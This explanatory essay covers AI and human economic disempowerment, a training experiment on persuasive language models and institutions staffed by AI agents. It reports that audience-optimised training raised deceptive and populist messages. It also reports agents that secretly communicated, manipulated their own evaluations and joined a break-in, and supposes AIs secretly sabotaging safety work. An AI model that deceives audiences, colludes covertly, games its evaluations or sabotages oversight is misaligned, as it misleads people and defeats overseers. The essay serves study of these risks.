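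Suppose a factory earns $100 a day with its workers and $40 without them, and a fight with them would cost it another $5. The factory is better off paying the workers anything up to $65 than losing them and having the fight. Once machines let it earn the full $100 without them, it would pay at most $5 to avoid a fight. Workers who need $20 a day to live can then no longer secure it by bargaining.

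AI may make the economy so large that looking after people costs almost nothing, as people often reply, but growth alone would not give the factory a reason to look after them. If the factory earned $1,000 a day, $20 would be a trivial expense, but it would still pay at most $5 to avoid a fight. An AI that left people alone could still make them poorer by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

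The argument applies only to an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them, so it does not refute Davidson's point about well-aligned AI. It also allows for laws that still bind after people lose their bargaining power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents operate through a kind of company with a human owner. It relies on such laws, because people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues say voting is one of the controls that may weaken, so the two sides partly disagree about how long governments would keep doing what voters want.

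If governments did, replacing wages might not be very hard. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American output. If the economy grew to ten times its present size and nobody earned a wage, a tax of 6 per cent of output would give people as much money as wages do now. Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sorts the main proposals for sharing out income once AI can do most work. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone a sum from taxes on AI and require them to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

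He also thinks we can wait, since a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with the help of AI. Moderately misaligned AI may not last long, because developers could set millions of AIs to work on the fault. Those AIs would either fix it or secretly sabotage the work, and sabotage would be the more familiar danger of AI that seeks power. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) cites researchers who disagree and want preparations to begin now. Their case is strongest for measures that depend on people's present bargaining power. A law that gives everyone a share of AI profits, for example, would be much easier to pass while companies still need workers and customers.

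The gradual story also requires AI to keep improving while the institutions around it decay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption these scenarios share. Chip factories and power grids depend on functioning states and markets, so a society that was falling apart might stop producing better AI before people lost all their influence, though that would also be a bad outcome.

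After criticising the paper, Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of its argument. In his story, AI that flatters people sells better than AI that tells them hard truths. People come to accept that AI systems may spend part of what they produce on their own aims. Anyone who wants to compete has to use such systems, which eventually keep more than 99 per cent of the proceeds. Meanwhile, fewer and fewer people want to hear that anything is wrong. Davidson found the story coherent, though less worrying than AI that seeks power.

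### Training AI to win customers, votes and attention

Researchers can test the claim that audiences reward AI for being less truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Moloch is Scott Alexander's name for destructive competition.

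For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. A language model then played twenty different customers, voters or readers, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the version that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

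El and Zou then tested the trained models on 1,024 new cases for each job. They used the simulated audience to compare the trained models with the untrained versions, and another language model to check the messages for false or harmful content. The table gives the results for the second training method.

| Job and model | Share of choices won against untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
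|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales, Qwen** | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales, Llama** | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Elections, Qwen** | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections, Llama** | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media, Qwen** | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media, Llama** | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although silicone was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing in Pakistan, it put the death toll at 80, when the figure in the news story was at least 78. Both models also wrote more populist campaign statements after training, including attacks on the "radical progressive left".

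The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49, a large increase from a low base. Some of the other increases are too small to mean much. Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, but when the checking model went over the untrained model's pitches three times, its count varied between 18 and 26. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods.

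El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models won at least as easily on average, and misleading sales pitches and populism still increased. But false election claims didn't increase on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. So the extent of the damage depends a good deal on the audience.

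Even so, the experiment is a clear case of selection producing deception that nobody asked for. The training procedure kept whatever the audience liked, regardless of whether it was true, and some of it was false. A company that trained its sales software this way could deceive customers without any employee deciding to, much as Wells Fargo's sales targets led to fake accounts that senior managers seldom ordered.

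A simulated audience can't show how real customers would react after a purchase. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), close to the simulated result. But these people never received a product. A buyer who finds that the watch case isn't silicone can return it, write an angry review or complain to a regulator, so a seller who depends on repeat business might train its software to be more honest. Voters and newsreaders have fewer chances to discover that a claim was false, which makes the result more worrying for politics and news than for product sales.

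Companies can also refuse to take part. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or for attention on social media.

### When AI does the buying

A simulated audience becomes more realistic if AI systems do people's shopping. El and Zou point out that a seller would then have good reason to train its software on simulated buyers, because the real buyers would be software too. Shopping by AI also bears on Davidson's belief that people with money will keep the economy serving them, since the economy would respond to the choices their software makes.

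A shopping agent will sometimes misjudge what its owner wants. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains when such mistakes distort prices. If millions of agents make independent mistakes in no particular direction, the mistakes roughly cancel out, and prices still reflect what people want. But if many agents run on the same model and share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, the mistakes add up, and prices reflect the bias as if it were a human preference.

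In a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, machines can either make goods for people or make more machines. Some faulty machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers can't always tell them from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium the faulty machines take over, all economic activity consists of machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

A small fault can spread when machines build their own replacements. Suppose a bakery's robots each build one replacement before wearing out after a year, and spend the rest of their time baking. One robot in a thousand has a fault that makes it and its descendants build an average of 1.1 replacements each, which leaves them less time to bake. If the number of sound robots stays the same, about a tenth of the robots are faulty after 50 years, and more than nine-tenths are after 100 years.

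The model gives Critch some support, because nobody in it wants people to go without bread, but it also fits Christiano's view that something must first go wrong with the machines. The model assumes that people rely on prices alone. In practice, the bakery's owner would probably notice that each robot was baking less bread every year and stop the robots from building more robots.

### Copies in place of colleagues

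AI systems that fill roles are interchangeable in a way people are not, since a developer can run a thousand copies of the same one. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests, found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

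These agents shared an aim that nobody had given them and divided the labour, so they came much closer to Pettit's idea of a group agent than the bond market does. The case also counts against the assumption that institutions staffed by AI would carry out orders more faithfully than those staffed by people. Hundreds of these agents departed from their instructions together, whereas an official who loses a file on purpose usually acts alone.

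Using copies of one AI model also weakens some safeguards that work with people. Requiring eight independent signatures cut the chance that a harmful task would go ahead from 46 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the signers were eight copies of one model that always responded alike, the chance would return to 46 per cent. Törnberg recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'.

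Because AI agents can be copied, researchers can run experiments with them that they couldn't run on people. Researchers who study whether officials or rules determine what an institution does have to wait for an official to die, fall ill or change jobs. Törnberg proposes placing matched populations of AI agents under different rules and comparing the results. If the agents are the same, any consistent difference must come from the rules. Putting different models under the same rules would test how much the outcome depends on the roles rather than on who fills them. The results might not apply to people, who respond to pay, reputation and punishment in ways that AI agents may not.

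### AI agents that hire people

In February 2026, a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents hire people for jobs in the physical world. *RentAHuman.ai* (Pereira, 2026) described it as a reversal of the usual debate about automation. An agent connects to the site through a software interface and posts a job with a budget. People nearby apply, and the site holds the payment in escrow until the job is done. The suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront, collecting a package and holding a sign on a busy corner.

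By early December the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over a hundred countries. Creating a profile takes little effort, so the number better indicates how many people were curious or wanted work than how much work they got. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reported in October that the site's success was still symbolic. A photograph with the article shows someone in Budapest who had found work through the site, holding a sign that reads "An AI hired me for this job", though that job presumably served mainly as publicity.

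RentAHuman, where AI agents hire people, is a clear example of a goal-directed system that acts through replaceable people. Suppose an agent needs a photograph of a shop's opening hours, and the first person it hires doesn't turn up. The agent can notice that the photograph is missing, offer more money, hire someone else or telephone the shop. So it meets List's conditions for being an agent, which a market probably doesn't. But the goal and the money usually come from whoever gave the agent its task.

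A person who takes such a job may know very little about its purpose. Collecting a package, for example, could be an errand or part of a theft. One person's refusal would rarely stop the theft. If 99 out of 100 people would turn down a suspicious job and 300 people see it, the chance that at least one accepts is about 95 per cent. Törnberg argues that because agents can be copied or replaced, accountability has to rest on an identifiable person or organisation behind each agent, with records of what the agent did.

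The site also shows that AI agents still depend on people for some things, which gives people bargaining power. But an agent that needs a worker doesn't need any particular one, so workers have this power only if they act together. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* predicts that AI will make organising workers harder and more necessary. Fulton's colleagues worked in the same factory and could agree not to work on the engines, but people who take single jobs from a website, in a hundred countries, may never find out who else has been asked.
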